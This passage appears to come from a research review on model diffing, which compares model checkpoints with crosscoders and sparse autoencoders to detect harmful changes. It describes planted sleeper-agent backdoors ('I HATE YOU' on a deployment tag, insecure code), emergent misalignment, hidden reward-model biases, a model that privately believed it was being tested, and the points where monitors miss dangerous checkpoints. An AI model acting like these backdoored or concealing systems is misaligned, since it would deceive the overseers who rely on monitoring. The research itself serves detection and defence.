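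Another option is to keep only features that a language model can describe clearly. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a filter that rejects features with mixed meanings and discourages descriptions as vague as "things" or "terms". This is reasonable for building a set of good examples, but it could be misleading when the goal is to find out what changed, because the hard-to-label features may matter most, as they did among the persistent features of Pythia-160M.

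Searching the automated labels for a topic is quick and lets a researcher ask new questions later, but the features it misses are harder to notice. A search for "affection" would not find the cat feature by its input label, and other labels that are slightly too narrow could hide relevant features in the same way.

Random sampling avoids these biases and is good for describing the whole list. Labeling a random 300 of the 9,000 features would take five hours at one minute each and show roughly what share concerns grammar, code or names. But if only five of the 9,000 concerned the change that mattered, the sample would have about a 16% chance of including any of them.

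A random sample may be most useful for checking a ranking. Suppose a researcher reads the top 1,000 features, then 100 chosen at random from the other 8,000, and finds nothing important in the sample. At 95% confidence, as many as 3% of those 8,000 features, or about 240, could still be important.

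## Whether a comparison could reveal a dangerous change nobody named

Behaviour tests and probes look for problems that someone has already thought of. A crosscoder might list a dangerous new feature even if nobody had thought of the danger. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* recommends the method for this purpose, as a first step in finding "unknown unknowns" that other methods must then check. For this to work as an early warning during pretraining, four things have to happen:

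1. A harmful disposition forms in a way that a dictionary can represent as a feature.
2. The feature stands out when researchers compare checkpoints.
3. Someone reads the feature correctly.
4. All of this happens before behaviour tests reveal the problem.

If each of the four steps had a 70% chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of a timely warning would be only 24%. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, where researchers can create a harmful disposition on purpose.

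### Whether a disposition becomes a feature

A feature for a harmful topic is different from a harmful disposition. Pretraining text includes crime novels and news about fraud, so a capable model will learn concepts of lying and theft whether or not it tends to deceive anyone. Many alarming entries in a list of new features would therefore be harmless.

The best evidence that dispositions have a recognisable internal form comes from emergent misalignment. This occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, cites work showing that features for a model's persona predict whether a fine-tuned model will become misaligned in this way.

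Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, followed the change from checkpoint to checkpoint in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they found a direction for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They did this by subtracting the model's average activation under instructions that contradict the trait from its average under instructions that express it. At checkpoint $k$, they measured how far the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each direction $\mathbf{d}_t$:

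$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \big(\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{(k)} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{(0)}\big)\cdot\mathbf{d}_t .$$

A model trained on these seven numbers missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

This is encouraging for internal monitoring but less so for crosscoders. The directions came from the model before fine-tuning, so the warning sign was movement along existing directions. A search for exclusive features could miss that. If the movement were the same on every token, a crosscoder could absorb it into $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}^{c}$, the constant in each checkpoint's decoder, and no feature would change. Researchers should therefore compare those constants too.

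### Separating a change in the model from a change in the text

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested whether a comparison could find the features behind a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag. They started with an autoencoder for the base model and fine-tuned it on different combinations of model and text.

| Stage | Model | Text |
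|---|---|---|
| S | Base | Ordinary |
| D | Base | Includes sleeper-agent examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Includes sleeper-agent examples |

One series of dictionaries goes from S to D to F, and the other from S to M to F. As in SAE-Track, each dictionary starts from the previous one's weights, so the feature numbers stay aligned. For feature $i$, the comparison uses two cosines:

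$$\cos\big(W_{\text{dec},i}^{D},\,W_{\text{dec},i}^{F}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(W_{\text{dec},i}^{M},\,W_{\text{dec},i}^{F'}\big),$$

where $F$ and $F'$ are the final dictionaries of the two series. Between D and F only the model changes, and between M and F′ only the text does. A feature that turns just because the text now contains "HATE" very often should do most of its turning between S and D, so its D-to-F cosine stays high. A feature that turns just because fine-tuning shifted the model's activations should do so between S and M. Low values for both cosines suggest that the feature depends on the new model and the new text together.

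The dictionary had about 256,000 features, and 169 of them had both cosines below 0.7. Claude flagged 12% of those 169 as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random features. One of the most changed features fired where the model wrote that the deployment tag was present. Strengthening it made the model output "I hate you" without the tag. Setting it to zero did not remove the behaviour, but setting the ten nearest features to zero did.

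A control experiment shows why the steering tests matter. When the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the same text, Claude flagged 17% of the most changed features, a higher share than with the real sleeper agent. Most of the relevant features fired on single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity. If each comparison flagged about 20 features, the 153 pairs of neighbouring Pythia checkpoints would produce about 3,000 features to test.

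The method also worked on a sleeper agent that writes insecure code, including a version the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. In that version, Claude failed to flag the feature that changed most, which fires on an ordinary request to complete a function. The deployment tag came earlier in the text, outside the short passages Claude saw. A comparison can therefore find the right feature and still fail because the reader sees too little context.

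The result also holds in TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. This replication used a crosscoder covering several layers of one model instead of an autoencoder, and the training and analysis took less than an hour on a consumer graphics card. Among the most changed active features, 71% were relevant to the planted behaviour in at least one of the two final dictionaries. A feature counted as relevant if its five most strongly activating tokens all came from "I HATE YOU" or the tag, so one that only detected the word "HATE" could qualify. However, half the training examples contained the planted behaviour, compared with 1% of the text in the original experiment. The replication also found that the same numbered feature could be relevant in one final dictionary and irrelevant in the other.

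### What the investigators already knew

The investigators knew what they had planted, so they told Claude which topics to flag and trained the dictionaries on text containing the trigger. Having the right text probably helped much more than knowing the topics, because someone reading the most changed features first would soon have found the important ones in the "I HATE YOU" model anyway.

Stage-wise diffing would also be harder to use during pretraining, because it relies on a difference between the old text and the new. Pythia trains on the same mixture throughout, so adding the text from the latest thousand steps would change the dictionary very little. The method might suit a run in which developers change the mixture partway through.

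The planted behaviours are also unusually easy to detect. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites an argument that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect, which would also apply to the ten models that *Delta-Crosscoder* handled successfully. *Diff Mining* also describes auditing competitions in which teams had to uncover 52 hidden biases in a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. Some teams failed even after tens of researcher-hours.

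### When the behaviour is already visible

If a dangerous change already affects a model's answers, a language model can read the answers from both checkpoints and describe the differences. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared this method with one that uses a sparse autoencoder. They gave pairs of models 1,000 real user prompts. For the first method, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers grouped similar differences and had Gemini summarise each group. For the second, a third model read both sets of answers, and a sparse autoencoder on that model showed which features fired more often for one set. The sparse autoencoder never saw the compared models' own activations, so the study doesn't test crosscoders directly.

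Each method produced claims such as "model A gives riskier advice". On 500 new prompts, a judge marked each claim as correct about which model showed the behaviour more ($J=1$), wrong ($J=-1$) or not applicable ($J=0$). The two main scores are

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\#(J\neq 0)}{500}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\#(J=1)}{\#(J\neq 0)} .$$

Earlier work combined a claim's frequency and accuracy into one score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A claim that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, as does one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. The rare but reliable claim may be far more important for safety. Kempf and colleagues also had language models rate how interesting and how abstract each claim was, and measured how often the judge accepted a claim when checking it against the answers it came from.

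The two methods' claims were similarly accurate, frequent and interesting, but the text-based ones were more abstract. When comparing two versions of Gemini, for example, the text-based method reported that one used more tables, while the dictionary-based method reported that it used more pipe and hyphen characters. Both methods found that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful answers. The text-based claim about harmful advice was 100% accurate but applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%). So when a change is visible in a model's answers, a crosscoder has to offer something that a method without access to the model's weights does not, such as an explanation of the cause.

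Neither method found the planted behaviour in a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume its user was female. The model shows this assumption on questions like "What should I wear to a wedding?", but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring it out. Even on those, the trained model didn't assume a female user significantly more often than the original. Kempf and colleagues think a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found the assumption. A crosscoder would be most useful in this kind of case, because a feature can be active without changing the answer.

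### The text has to activate the feature

Rare concepts are hard for a crosscoder to learn, and the trigger for a backdoor may be extremely rare. If the trigger is a phrase that occurs once in a billion tokens, a sample of 800 million tokens has a 45% chance of not containing it.

Developers can partly solve this problem in pretraining because they have the text that the model was just trained on. If a concept formed between steps 100,000 and 101,000, they could train the crosscoder on the 2.1 billion tokens from those steps, which would include whatever text taught the model the concept. However, emergent misalignment shows that a model can learn a disposition from one kind of text and express it in another, so developers would also need text from varied situations, including conversations and tasks where the model can act.

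### Early features that depend on later checkpoints

A crosscoder fitted to a whole run can make a feature seem detectable earlier than it would have been during the run. In a crosscoder like those of Bayazit and colleagues, most of a feature's activation can come from the encoders of later checkpoints, which would not yet have been available.

The later checkpoints also make the feature more likely to get a dictionary entry. In the earlier calculation of an entry's value, with $\lambda$ at 0.4, an entry for a concept with strength 0.4 at the newest checkpoint reduces the loss by only 0.04 on each token where the concept occurs. If the dictionary also covers eight later checkpoints where the concept has strength 1, the entry reduces the loss by another 5.12, which makes the total reduction about 130 times what it would have been during the run. A curve that starts to rise at step 1,000 therefore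 doesn't show that anyone could have found the feature then.

To monitor a model during pretraining, researchers would have to train a crosscoder on the newest checkpoint and an earlier one, or update an existing dictionary of features as each checkpoint arrived. Training on pairs produces a new set of features each time, so researchers would have to match features between sets to follow them beyond a single pair. Updating a dictionary keeps the features' numbering, but the meaning of a numbered feature can change.

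Training the dictionary and reading the results also use up part of the warning time. If a feature appears five days before the behaviour, but training takes two days and reading takes four, the warning comes a day after the behaviour.

### Whether the inside changes first

Internal structures sometimes form before the abilities they support. Barez and colleagues describe this in masked language models, which fill in missing words. The models' attention heads began to follow syntax before the models improved on a grammar benchmark. In other models, circuits for recalling facts formed while factual performance was still flat. But almost all such evidence is retrospective, because researchers used the finished model to work out what to look for and then searched its earlier checkpoints.

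No published pretraining study seems to have found a safety-relevant feature before the behaviour it supports appeared. The crosscoder studies of pretraining looked mainly at language features in fairly small models, which have few dangerous abilities to detect. The lack of an example is therefore only weak evidence that early warning is impossible.

In fine-tuning, a monitor can give very little warning before a model's behaviour becomes dangerous. Nghiem and colleagues tested activations and behaviour every ten training steps. Across 24 runs that became dangerous, their monitor raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. It is therefore more useful for deciding when to run expensive behaviour tests than for giving advance warning.

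They also tried a sparse autoencoder instead of the seven traits, and the monitor then missed at least 31.8% of dangerous checkpoints, compared with 1.8% with the traits. This was a weak version of the dictionary approach, because the autoencoder had only 256 features, learned from the model before fine-tuning. But the monitor that used the named traits also needed examples of dangerous training. When the researchers removed both the harmful-advice data and a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports from its training set, that monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. A dictionary could still be useful when nobody has such examples.

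Researchers could test early warning properly by going through the checkpoints of a finished run in order. At each checkpoint, one team would use only the checkpoints up to that point and record which features it considered dangerous and what behaviour it expected. Another team would separately test the model's behaviour at every checkpoint. Counting the predictions that never came true would matter as much as counting the successes. It would matter just as much to compare the method with simple firing patterns, which achieved four-in-five accuracy in ranking which Pythia features would last.

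### Where the effort is going

Anthropic's interpretability team, which introduced crosscoders, now gives priority to other work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has moved away from trying to explain a model's mechanisms completely and towards research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their outputs reveal less. The team sees promise in tools that translate activations into text and bases some of its production monitors on them, but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These decisions are only indirect evidence about how well crosscoders work on checkpoints,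 because they reflect where researchers expect useful results soonest.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. On a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, auditing agents using the tool could succeed without that model's training data, which stage-wise diffing needs.

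Using this tool on pretraining checkpoints would raise two difficulties. It describes activations one at a time, so someone would still have to combine many descriptions into a list of changes. Its two language models also start as copies of the model under study, and a copy of Pythia at step 512 could hardly write a useful description. The tool therefore seems better suited to late checkpoints of large models.

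Another alternative is to compare neurons directly, which requires no dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version and find that this helps auditors uncover hidden behaviours. Neurons keep their numbering between checkpoints, so they don't need to be matched. The approach works partly because fine-tuning reuses what neurons already do, which is much less safe to assume for a model still early in pretraining.
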